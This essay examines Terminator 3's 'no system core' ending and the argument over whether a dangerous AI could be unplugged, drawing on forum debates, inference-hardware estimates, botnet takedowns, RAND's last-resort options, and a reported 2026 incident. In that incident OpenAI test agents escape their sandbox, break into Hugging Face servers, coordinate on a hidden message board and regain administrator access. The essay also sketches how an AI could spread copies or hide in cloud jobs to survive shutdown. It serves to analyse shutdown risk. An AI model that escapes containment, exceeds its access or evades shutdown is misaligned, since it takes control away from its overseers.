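# Terminator 3's "There is no system core" and the claim that we could just unplug a dangerous AI

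## What does the ending of Terminator 3 say about Skynet?

*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) is the third film in a science fiction series about Skynet, a military artificial intelligence that starts a nuclear war against humanity and then hunts the survivors with robots called Terminators. Near the end, the heroes reach the place where they expect to find the computer running Skynet and learn that no such computer exists. Skynet is software spread over machines around the world, so nobody can switch it off. People who argue about the dangers of AI now cite the scene against the claim that a dangerous AI is no great threat because someone could always unplug it.

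### The road to Crystal Peak

John Connor has known since childhood that he will lead the human resistance in a future war against Skynet. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), he and his mother destroyed the research that a company called Cyberdyne would have used to build it, and the war did not come in 1997 as foretold. By the third film he is in his twenties, with no fixed address or phone. Two Terminators arrive from the future. The T-X has come to kill John's future lieutenants, and the other, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, has come to protect John and his future wife, a veterinarian named Kate Brewster. Schwarzenegger's Terminator tells them that destroying the research only postponed the nuclear attack, which the characters call Judgment Day, and that it will happen within hours.

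Kate's father, Lieutenant General Robert Brewster of the US Air Force, runs the military programme that took over Cyberdyne's work. He has a version of Skynet ready but has not yet connected it to the military network when a virus starts spreading through the world's computers. According to the chronology on Terminator Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, the virus hits air traffic control, power plants and communications first and military systems later. It is hard to destroy because it keeps changing and doesn't depend on any central point. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses Brewster to activate Skynet so that it can hunt down the virus. The virus turns out to be Skynet itself, so when Brewster gives in, he connects it to the American nuclear arsenal.

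The T-X fatally wounds Brewster. Before he dies, he directs John and Kate to Crystal Peak, a base inside a mountain in the Sierra Nevada. John believes it houses Skynet's system core, a single central computer whose destruction would stop the attack, and they set off to blow it up. A July 2003 Slashdot reviewer named "I've got enough C-4 to blow up ten supercomputers!" the best unintentionally funny line (C-4 is a plastic explosive). The line suggests that the heroes picture Skynet as a large machine in a room.

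John and Kate find a fallout shelter for important officials behind the blast doors. It is decades old and independent of modern computer networks. Kate realises that her father sent them there to keep them alive. The missiles launch. Frightened people ask over the radio who is in charge, and John answers that he is.

### The words of the narration

The famous line comes right after this, in John's voice, over a montage of the destruction. IMDb's *Terminator 3*, a page of questions and answers about the film, transcribes the whole speech. John says that when Skynet became self-aware, it had already "spread into millions of computer servers across the planet". (A server is a computer that stores data or runs programs for other computers.) He adds "ordinary computers in office buildings, dorm rooms, everywhere", and calls Skynet "software in cyberspace". The two sentences that matter for the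 argument about unplugging come next: "There was no system core. It could not be shut down."

The popular version of the line, "There is no system core", slightly misquotes the narration, which is in the past tense. *On the Terminator*, a post on a Baylor University blog, closes with the cyberspace line and also has it in the past tense. The difference is small, but it shows that John is looking back. He gives the time of the attack, 6:18 p.m., and admits that the Terminator had tried to tell him the truth and he had not wanted to hear it. He is explaining why a plan failed, which he understood only when it was too late to try another. "Could not" does not mean "never", because in the future the Terminators come from, humans eventually defeat Skynet after decades of war.

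John's account also differs from the usual plot summaries on a point that bears on unplugging. He says the software spread first and became self-aware later. SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 3* says a newly self-aware Skynet started the virus to trick the military into giving it autonomy, and the chronology on Terminator Wiki follows the same order. If the encyclopedias are right, a dangerous Skynet was confined for some period, however short, to a limited set of machines that somebody could in principle have turned off. If John is right, there may have been no such period, because the software had already spread to computers in dorm rooms by the time it became self-aware. Terminator Wiki acknowledges that the film doesn't explain how Skynet surfaced as a virus. The narration is better evidence of what the writers meant the audience to believe, but it is one sentence and probably can't support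 a theory of how Skynet came about.

### Retaliation and the missing plug

In *Terminator 2*, Schwarzenegger's character gives a different account of why switching Skynet off fails. The military puts Skynet online on August 4, 1997 and takes human decisions out of strategic defence. Skynet learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern Time on August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by firing American missiles at Russia because it expects Russia to fire back. Russia does, and three billion people die.

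In the second film's story, people try to unplug Skynet, and their attempt sets off the war. Nothing in that account requires Skynet to be spread over many machines, and it could be in one building. It survives because it controls nuclear weapons and treats an attempt at shutdown as an attack. *Terminator 3* adds a separate reason that shutdown can fail, which is that there is nothing to unplug. The two reasons call for different precautions. Keeping missiles out of its control would have disarmed the second film's Skynet, but it would not have removed the third film's software from a single office computer. A complete list of infected machines would be little use against an AI that launches missiles as soon as someone starts shutting those machines down.

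Skynet's attack in the third film may also be partly retaliation. Terminator Wiki describes it as apparently unprovoked, but notes that Brewster activates Skynet with an order to eliminate the virus, which is part of Skynet. He has unknowingly told Skynet to delete itself. On this reading, Skynet is reacting to an attempt to shut it down, much as it did in the earlier film.

Other Terminator stories, made both before and after *Terminator 3*, give Skynet a core or central base that can be destroyed. In *T2 3-D: Battle Across Time*, a theme park attraction that Cameron made for Universal Studios in the 1990s, a Terminator destroys Skynet's "system core" inside a pyramid, so some of the audience for *Terminator 3* had already seen a core destroyed. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), which follows on from the third film, the resistance destroys a base called Skynet Central in San Francisco, though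 most of Skynet's network survives. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), the resistance destroys a Skynet core in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in 2029, but that film sets aside the events of *Terminator 3*. So does *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), in which a different AI takes Skynet's place. Richard Edwards, who found the third film's twist prescient in the Space.com retrospective *'Terminator 3': Average movie, fantastic ending*, complained that the later films never came to terms with what it implied. That is probably because an action film needs a target its heroes can destroy.

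### An ending chosen for the story

The ending began as a plot surprise, not as a thesis about computer networks. According to Sarasota Magazine's *I'll Be Back* (2006), Mostow wanted non-stop action with a big surprise at the end, and he wanted only a handful of the some 2,000 people involved in the production to know what it was. He brought in two college classmates, John Brancato and Michael Ferris, to rewrite an existing script. Screen Rant quotes Brancato as saying that the decision to show Judgment Day at last "justified the film's existence", and that without it the film would have seemed "safe, expected" or "paint-by-numbers". His remarks concern the nuclear war rather than the missing system core, which serves the plot by making the heroes' mission impossible and putting them in a bomb shelter when the bombs fall.

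Mostow has credited the film's independent financing with making so dark an ending possible. He still had a safer ending in reserve in case test audiences or executives objected, but sources differ on what it was. According to Screen Rant, Mostow shot an additional scene in which a T-850, the model Schwarzenegger plays in this film, arrives in the bunker and averts Judgment Day at the last moment. Screen Rant doesn't mention a core. Terminator Wiki's *Terminator 3* page describes a partly shot ending in which another T-850 appears at Crystal Peak and destroys the Skynet system core. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes footage or a script page, so it is unclear which is right. If the wiki is right, Mostow had an alternative ending in which Skynet did have a core, located where John thought it was, and the choice between the two versions depended on how a test audience felt.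 That would be a reason not to treat "no system core" as a considered prediction. The idea could still be right, since writers can arrive at something true while looking for a twist.

### Does the story hold together?

Viewers noticed a problem with the ending within weeks. Skynet runs on the world's computers, most of which are in or near cities, and it drops nuclear weapons on the cities. In an entry on the website Movie Mistakes dated August 30, 2003, Watts (2003) concluded that Skynet had "actually committed suicide". The correction printed with the entry gives what has become the standard reply, which is that bombing the major cities would destroy a large share of the computers, but Skynet could carry on with the millions that remained.

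That reply overlooks several problems that fans debate on TV Tropes' *Headscratchers* page. Surviving computers would need electricity, but a nuclear war would cause lasting power cuts nearly everywhere. They would also need to reach one another, but the war would wreck most of the internet's infrastructure along with the cities. One contributor adds that many machines would have been out of reach from the start, because they sit behind routers and firewalls that ignore unrequested traffic. Another answers that Skynet, given enough time to prepare, could have corrupted the software updates that manufacturers send to those routers. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, a burst of energy, can also burn out electronics. The best answer from Skynet's defenders on this point is that the war threw humanity into chaos and gave Skynet time to rebuild.

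Their stronger argument is that Skynet waited to attack until it had full access to the military's mainframes, which they say are in hardened sites with their own emergency generators. Skynet would still be running in hundreds of places even if the whole commercial internet disappeared. This explains how Skynet survives, but it fits poorly with John's narration. As another contributor objects, John describes ordinary computers in offices and dorm rooms, and on this account most of Skynet's spread to them was wasted effort. A Skynet that survives in a few hundred bunkers also has fixed locations that can be attacked. Someone in the same thread points out that the resistance would have to destroy those bases anyway, and that Skynet's own missiles would already have knocked out most of the civilian machines. Skynet would therefore be much closer to having a set of system cores after the war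 than it was the day before.

The writers never settled whether each infected computer holds all of Skynet or only a fragment. If every machine has a complete copy, one working machine with power is enough for Skynet to survive. If Skynet exists only while millions of machines work together, cutting the links between them would stop it as effectively as destroying a core. Skynet's own nuclear attack at 6:18 p.m. cuts most of those links.

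The plot also includes a point when people could have refused to connect Skynet. The virus can disrupt military systems before Brewster activates Skynet, but Skynet locks out the human operators and seizes the weapons only after he connects it to the secure military network. Terminator Wiki's chronology puts the launch one hour after activation. Brewster is reluctant, but his superior pressures him, and John, Kate and the Terminator reach his office a few minutes too late to stop him. If they had arrived in time, the software would still have been on computers in office buildings and dorm rooms, with no core to attack and no obvious way to remove it, but it would not have controlled the missiles.

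## How is the scene used against the claim that we could just unplug an AI?

People use the scene to answer the claim that someone could simply unplug a dangerous AI. President Barack Obama made a light-hearted version of this claim in a conversation with MIT Media Lab director Joi Ito that Wired published on October 12, 2016, according to MIT News. Obama suggested keeping someone close to the power cord. Crosbie, who covered the interview for Inverse, reported that Obama thought machines with no regard for people were still a "reasonably long way away".

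### The case for pulling the plug

A stronger version of the claim starts from the fact that every AI runs on physical machines, which can't compute anything without electricity. No program can hold a mechanical breaker closed once a person has opened it. The most capable systems also need a lot of specialised hardware, which is expensive, uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. So as long as people control the electricity, know where the hardware is and act early, they can stop any AI that runs on it. Someone can accept this argument and still expect AI systems to behave badly at times, because the claim is about how much damage they can do.

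The claim that we could just unplug a dangerous AI is appealing partly because it is familiar. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a Vox article by Joshua Keating, traces the idea to tech support, where the usual advice for a malfunctioning computer is to turn it off and on again. Ben Gelman, a data scientist at the cybersecurity company Sophos, gives a more technical defence in *Modern solutions could save the day in many AI disaster films*, an IBM article by Gomstyn and Jonker that seems to date from early 2025. Asked how engineers would have handled Skynet, he said that with air-gapped hardware, meaning machines with no connection to outside systems, "you shut down these physical systems and the AI turns off".

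Gelman's version depends on the AI never getting out, while Ben Rosenfeld's allows for an AI that has. Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, proposed simple mechanical breakers, unconnected to the internet, that would trip automatically in an emergency and cut power to the internet, and so to AI. His reason for wanting them is a warning of human extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. His plan accounts for the possibility that there is no single plug by pulling a great many at once, but this would shut down the internet and require many countries to cooperate. On the day Rosenfeld published his proposal, Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. A weakness of any national switch is that it leaves foreign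 systems running, as the quotation in Hale's title suggests when it continues "created in the US".

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) study power cuts in detail and make a more modest case for them. They found that a cut would be most useful when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and its developer can't stop the software. They treat it as the last and least precise of six possible responses, and they doubt that US authorities could carry one out quickly within the law. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building their own emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

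### The no-core argument, step by step

The reply that people take from *Terminator 3* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI has spread to many machines.
2. Losing any one of those machines does not stop it.
3. Nobody can stop all of them in time.
4. Therefore nobody can shut the AI down.

The film dramatises the spread through the virus plot, though only John's narration gives its scale.

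The film asserts that Skynet would survive the loss of a machine, but never shows someone destroying an infected computer and Skynet carrying on without it. The heroes do run out of time, which partly dramatises the claim that nobody could stop every machine in time, but they spend that time looking for a core. The military's one countermeasure against the virus is to activate Skynet. Nobody tries to disconnect networks or shut down infected computers in large numbers, so the audience never learns whether that would have worked and has only John's narration for the conclusion that Skynet couldn't be shut down.

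The argument depends mostly on the words "in time". People could clean or switch off a million computers if they had years to do it and the software stayed where it was. Colgan and colleagues state the condition more exactly, saying that cutting power is unlikely to work if an AI can set itself up on other hardware faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Whether unplugging would work could therefore differ from one AI to the next. The argument doesn't apply to Gelman's proposal, because an AI that never leaves its air-gapped machines doesn't satisfy the first premise.

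### Writers who cite the scene

Chris McInnes, a wing commander in the Royal Australian Air Force, used the ending in *The Future of War* (2019), as part of a series on science fiction and war. He wanted military readers to stop treating AI and autonomous weapons as the same thing. He complained that United Nations talks on conventional weapons concentrated on killer robots and neglected AI's wider influence on the choice of targets. The film illustrated his point because its heroes fight robots while Skynet wins on the networks. He called the search for a core futile, since Skynet is "everywhere and nowhere", and concluded that AI's "non-physical existence" makes it hard to manage.

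That phrase goes too far, because Skynet runs on physical computers that need electricity. They are hard to unplug because there are too many of them and nobody has a list. McInnes's other lesson from the film holds up better. He thought General Brewster was right to hesitate before activating Skynet, because nobody knows how a system that learns will develop. The decision to connect an AI matters much more if people can't switch it off later.

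*Why AIs will be impossible for us to kill*, a post by funkervogt on the Future Timeline forum, builds a more detailed argument on the scene. It was posted in or after May 2021, when funkervogt's account was opened. It begins with John's discovery and predicts that AIs "will definitely distribute their minds across many computers" to protect themselves. It then describes an AI that runs on ten computers in ten buildings across a continent. Each of these primary computers does a tenth of the AI's processing and stores a tenth of its memory. Ten backup computers in other places each copy the data of one particular primary every hour.

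Suppose someone blows up one of the primaries. Its backup detects the loss of contact, switches on and takes over the work. The AI loses at most an hour of data from a tenth of its memory and slows down for a moment. It now has 19 computers and starts looking for a twentieth. funkervogt concludes that an attacker would have to destroy all the computers almost simultaneously, and that even a nuclear war might not do so if there were enough of them.

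The example doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion. An attacker who knew which computers were paired could permanently erase a tenth of the AI's memory by destroying a primary and its backup before the AI found a replacement. Destroying five of the twenty computers at random would have a 48 per cent chance of eliminating at least one pair. It is unclear whether the AI could carry on without a tenth of its memory, but the loss would be far more serious than the death of a brain cell, which is funkervogt's comparison for losing one of Skynet's computers. That comparison suits a network of millions of machines much better than a network of twenty.

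Each backup also takes over when it loses contact with its primary, even if the primary is still running. If someone cuts a cable between them, the AI may end up with two versions of the same tenth. If the cut separates all ten primaries from one another, no site has more than a fragment of the AI. The scheme therefore protects the AI well against bombs but much less well against an internet failure. In the thread's only reply, a user named andmar74 accepts the conclusion on condition that the AI can already hack into computers, split itself into pieces and build in redundancy, which is most of what funkervogt needed to prove. andmar74 adds that an AI that clever could defeat people in thousands of other ways.

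The film also comes up in *In considering runaway AGI scenarios, is Terminator all that inaccurate?*, a thread on the discussion forum The Motte. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The thread probably dates from late October 2022, since one comment urges readers to install a security patch for OpenSSL 3 due that Tuesday. An unnamed commenter bets that an advanced AI could spread its computations over "millions if not billions" of devices. Stopping it might mean destroying everything connected to the internet worldwide, with perfect coordination, before the AI gained too much computing power. The commenter adds that this was part of the third film, though the argument doesn't depend on the film.

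One of the other commenters in the thread points out that people can't even stop most botnets, which are networks of infected computers that run someone else's software without their owners' knowledge. But another thinks that spreading quietly would be a mistake for Skynet, because people might shut it down before it was ready, and that starting a nuclear war was the better move.

The original poster, who sets aside every film after the second, defends the idea that Skynet has a central core, arguing that a paranoid AI might avoid making backups because one with slightly different goals could become a rival. Several commenters answer that identical copies would have no reason to diverge. Their opponents reply that if an AI were split between two continents and the link failed, neither half could check how the other had changed, and each might decide to attack first. If they are right, spreading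 out carries a risk for the AI that John doesn't mention in his narration, and a capable AI might prefer to stay in one place.

Edwards praised the twist in a piece of film criticism on Space.com, not in an argument about shutdown. He found a Skynet that had effectively become the web more threatening than a supercomputer in a desert cavern. He mentioned current worries about AI but no actual AI that had spread in this way.

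None of these writers quotes the system core line word for word. Only funkervogt and the commenter on The Motte use the ending to argue that people couldn't stop an AI. Nobody seems to have counted how often the line appears in such arguments, so calling it a standard reply would be rash.

### Blockchains and viruses

Many people reach the same conclusion without the scene. In *This Is How We Create Skynet* (2025), the software developer Mike Cann recalls thinking that people could pull the plug on a threatening AI's data centre, and that even if it spread to several, its enormous need for computing power would give it away. Blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers with no central authority, changed his mind. He counted 21,189 computers, or nodes, in the Bitcoin network, and bringing the network down would mean shutting off every one of them.

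Cann acknowledges that Bitcoin's network can't run a large AI model, so he points to five services that offer decentralised access to graphics processors, the chips that AI models usually run on. He argues that if their networks are built like Bitcoin's, an AI on them would be just as hard to stop. However, he had not looked closely at how they work, and if a company is in charge of a network, a court can send it an order. An AI would also have to pay for the chips. To show that it could, Cann cites Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that became known as the first "AI millionaire" in 2024, largely through donations of cryptocurrency. Payment is important to the comparison because thousands of people keep Bitcoin running by choice, and an AI would need to give the owners of its machines a reason to keep it running.

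The comparison with computer viruses applies even if no owner wants to keep the AI running. A virus copies itself from device to device, so switching off one infected computer leaves the others infected. An AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are also stored in files that people can copy, though these files are vastly larger than a virus. Like a virus, an AI could hide, perhaps by running in a cloud service under the name of an ordinary job. The ILOVEYOU virus spread in 2000 because people made the mistake of opening an email attachment, and a persuasive AI might similarly talk someone into restarting it after a shutdown.

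GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* pairs Skynet with the Morris Worm, a self-copying program that halted a tenth of the early internet in less than a day. Like Skynet, the worm had no core, but administrators removed most of it within days. The centre uses the episode to argue for preparation, because the US Defense Department's research agency set up an emergency team only after the worm struck.

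In the CNBC article *If AI attempts to take over world*, Williams (2025) quotes Dev Nag, founder of the AI company QueryPal, who thinks that building shutdown mechanisms teaches AI systems to resist them, much as a virus mutates against a vaccine. That could be true even of an AI in a single room. Williams also writes that AI is already past the point where someone could simply unplug it, and mentions its sprawling data centres. Their size alone doesn't establish that, because a data centre is still in a known place and depends on a power supply.

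By 2026 the argument was familiar enough that chatbots gave it when asked. *If A.I. starts to go off the rails* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a New Yorker cover on which a man in a lab coat tugs at a plug that won't come out. Reynolds asked four chatbots whether pulling the plug would stop a malevolent AI, and had one of them, Claude, summarise the answers. All four agreed that cutting the power works on an isolated machine, but that there is "rarely just one plug". Some added that cloud software restarts failed programs automatically, so a data centre's ordinary tools might undo a shutdown without the AI doing anything.

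### Skynet in the news

News stories that mentioned Skynet in 2026 often meant the Skynet of the earlier films. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press story of July 26, reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for July 22, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. They retold Judgment Day from the second film and used the films to discuss military AI, including the Israeli targeting system Lavender. They also wrote that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". They didn't mention the ending of *Terminator 3*, although an AI getting onto another company's computers resembles the third film more than the second.

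VICE likewise recalled that Skynet attacked because people planned to shut it down, and connected this with experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests whether AI models resist being switched off. These experiments resemble *Terminator 2*, in which Skynet can be unplugged and fights to prevent it. Journalists who write about them therefore have little reason to cite the *Terminator 3* scene, in which Skynet has no system core to shut down.

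The radio host Kim Komando (2026) argued in *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan* that evil film computers like Skynet are the wrong picture, because an AI needs only a goal to cause harm. She preferred the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water for Mickey Mouse until the workshop floods. She chose it to show that nobody has to be evil, but the scene also shows that destroying one broom doesn't stop the rest. When Mickey chops the broom in half, he gets two brooms, and soon there are hundreds. The audience sees this happen, whereas in *Terminator 3* the narrator explains it.

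## Could a real AI run without a core, and could it still be shut down?

*Terminator 3* leaves open whether Skynet is one mind divided among many weak computers or many complete copies, each on a machine powerful enough to run it. The office and dorm-room computers John describes suggest a divided Skynet, but it makes more sense that Skynet survived a nuclear war if it had complete copies. A real AI's ability to run in either way would depend largely on the hardware it could get.

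### What a model needs in order to run

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. For each token, the computer passes a list of numbers through the model's layers in order, and each layer does arithmetic with its own share of the weights. The weights therefore have to be in memory that the chips can read quickly. If the layers are on different machines, each machine must wait for the previous one's result. The model can't start the next token until it has finished the last, so adding machines provides more memory but also causes more delay.

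AI companies avoid most of the waiting by putting several graphics processors in one server and joining them with very fast links. Eight of Nvidia's H200 processors together have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a complete copy of a very large model.

Home computers would do much worse. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up 4 bits. The file is 500 gigabytes, which takes about 11 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Divided equally among 32 home computers, it takes up almost 16 gigabytes of memory on each. If a message needs 50 milliseconds to get from one computer to the next, a full circuit of all 32 takes 1.6 seconds and produces one token. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 27 minutes, and a task that needs a million tokens takes over 18 days.

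Faster broadband would hardly help, because the computers send each other only a few kilobytes per token and most of the delay comes from distance and routing. The 1.6 seconds leaves out the time each computer spends reading its weights. At 50 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for a home computer's memory, reading all 500 gigabytes would add ten seconds per token.

The file size in the example is realistic. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, has a trillion parameters, stores most of them in 4 bits each and takes up roughly 600 gigabytes. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. It uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the ten seconds of reading to about a third of a second. But different tokens need different parameters, so the computers still have to hold all the parameters. The delay between machines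 also stays the same.

People have run large models over the internet in roughly this way. The research project Petals ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on volunteers' graphics cards at about one token a second. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect similarly pooled consumer graphics cards to run models too big for any one card. Such systems get more done by working on many texts at once, so that no computer sits idle waiting for the others. In the example, 32 texts in progress would yield about 20 tokens a second in total, although each text would still grow by only one token every 1.6 seconds. An AI running like this could do plenty of slow work in parallel, but it would struggle to outpace people disconnecting its machines.

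It would also be fragile. If each of the 32 computers is online 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all of them are online only 19 per cent of the time. With a second computer for each part, every part is available 92 per cent of the time, but this takes twice as many machines. The scheme of ten primaries and ten backups on the Future Timeline forum uses the same remedy.

### The file-size objection

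Malicious software spreads easily partly because it is small. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes and fit into a single network packet. It infected some 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes. The model in the example is more than a billion times larger. Slammer could run on any computer that could receive it, but most computers that could download the model couldn't run it. Someone might also notice an 11-hour download.

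This is a good objection to Skynet as John describes it, but it is weaker against an AI that runs complete copies of itself on better hardware. Small models keep improving, and one with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each is about 15 gigabytes. It downloads in 20 minutes at the same speed and fits on one good gaming computer. An AI could also rent or hijack machines in data centres, where the chips are fast and close together. The 500-gigabyte file would download in under seven minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

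Adequate hardware doesn't have to be in a data centre either. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a statement by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, describes how the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in. One reader commented that the model runs on four "sparks", apparently meaning Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. If so, hardware that fits on a desk can run a model good enough for professional security work.

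But better hardware makes an AI easier to find. There are fewer suitable machines than ordinary computers, and a rented one comes with a bill and a company that can close the account. A hijacked one has an owner who may wonder why it is so busy. To be fast and capable, an AI therefore has to give up some of the obscurity that protects Skynet in the dorm rooms.

Many complete copies of open-weight models already exist, and no company can recall them. Most do nothing until a person runs them, so the ability to shut down an AI depends on whether it could place and start its own copies. In controlled tests, some models have copied themselves to another machine and started the copy. Staying hidden on a network whose owners are looking for the copies is much harder.

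### Stopping software that has no centre

Criminals have run software without a centre for years, and the authorities have sometimes beaten it. GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords from between 500,000 and a million infected computers. These machines formed a peer-to-peer network, passing instructions among themselves, so there was no central server to seize. In 2014 the FBI, with police forces and companies in several countries, fed the machines false lists of peers so that they contacted servers the investigators controlled instead of one another. A court order let the investigators block the web addresses the software used as a fallback.

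They didn't need to switch off any victim's computer. The criminals lost control of the network within days, though cleaning the machines went on for months. A new version of the software appeared that July, so the operation didn't end the threat. But it showed that a network with no core can still have a weak point in how its machines find each other.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each day it generated a list of web addresses where it would look for instructions, and a coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked them first. Its makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and also used peer-to-peer communication. The coalition still cut off most of the infected machines. The makers eventually abandoned the worm, but six years after the coalition took over those addresses, nearly a million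 computers were still infected.

The two cases are more alike than they seem, because in both, defenders cut the software's communications long before they removed it. What survived of Conficker was mostly a worm that never received further orders. It could not be shut down in the sense John's narration means, but it was no longer much use to anyone.

An AI might not be so helpless when cut off. A complete copy of a capable model can decide what to do next without outside instructions, and it might notice that its list of peers was false and write a new way to communicate. The method that stopped GameOver Zeus would work far better against an AI divided among many computers, because it can't run at all without the connections between them. Conficker could sit unnoticed on an old office computer for years because it used almost none of the machine's resources, but a large model needs too much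 to do the same.

### RAND's options of last resort

The most detailed study of the worst case is Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), published by RAND, a US research organisation. Vermeer assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked for technical measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, although he expected them to be an important part of any wider strategy.

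One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions. Nobody knows how much damage they would do to computers, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts it tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-protected targets.

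The pulse might do more harm to power grids, which people would need at least as much as the AI did. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the option probably isn't viable, and that cutting power to the targets would be better if they were known.

Shutting down the internet is less violent but harder than it sounds. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

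- **Routing.** The largest network operators could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all the servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
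- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Any of these would also hurt people, since banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants all rely on the internet. They would stop the AI from spreading or coordinating but wouldn't remove it, so people would then have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

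Vermeer thought the third option, fighting the AI with other software, was relatively more likely to work, but called it highly speculative. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would track down and delete the rogue. But a hunter restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to win, and a less restricted one might become a second rogue. Digital vermin could have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it.

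The hunter would have a clear advantage in computing power. Its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue would have to break into scattered machines and use theirs. The slow circuit of 32 home computers shows how much relying on scattered machines could slow the rogue down.

Vermeer found that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and concluded that governments should plan together beforehand and put prevention first. His study supports the no-core argument if the argument's first premise is true, but doesn't show that the premise is true. He assumed the AI could survive without human maintainers, and he excluded local action and any international cooperation that would take long to arrange. An AI that had reached only a few dozen data centres would be much easier to stop.

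### The break-in at Hugging Face

The real case closest to the film is the break-in behind "Skynet Day". On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company didn't yet know which model was responsible. It described a swarm of short-lived computing environments, with control points that moved themselves between public services. One reader commented that this was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another agreed but said the film was Terminator 3.

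Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out through a service for installing software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their 17,600 actions failed, and that an agent ran its destructive cloud commands only as simulations.

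Many agents took part, and most of them ran on a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They were supposed to work separately, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that they had turned the software service into a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up work. The agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the service in early July. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had made a new board.

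The attack did spread. In its technical report, OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents had run code. The agents also used a program on the cloud platform Modal as a base for further attacks, and kept stolen credentials in an account at another company. But the models were running in OpenAI's tests and sending commands to these other machines, not moving to them.

OpenAI's two public statements neither report that weights were copied to outside computers nor explicitly rule it out. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a Substack post, argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy is running elsewhere, while conceding that one doesn't seem very likely. The demand is reasonable, because an AI company can stop agents that depend on its own computers but not a copy whose location it doesn't know.

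Hugging Face ended its part of the incident by closing the security holes, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling the stolen credentials. It couldn't have unplugged the AI, because it didn't know whose it was. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated on July 12. That was a week before an alert led OpenAI to investigate.

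OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 staff investigated another alert, linked it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 19 agents from a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, which didn't require the earlier agents to still be running.

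Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it was able to shut the model down. It blocked the hacking test on July 20, and by July 23 it had locked away the research model's weights and, as far as it knew, shut down everything that used that family of models. On July 29 it found one more version, which was getting little traffic, and shut that down too.

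## What do researchers make of the comparison?

### Can a film be evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than two decades, thinks people shouldn't argue from films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a 2007 essay on the website Read the Sequences, he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people first mention something like the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. An author decides what happens in a story, so its events aren't evidence that anything similar is likely.

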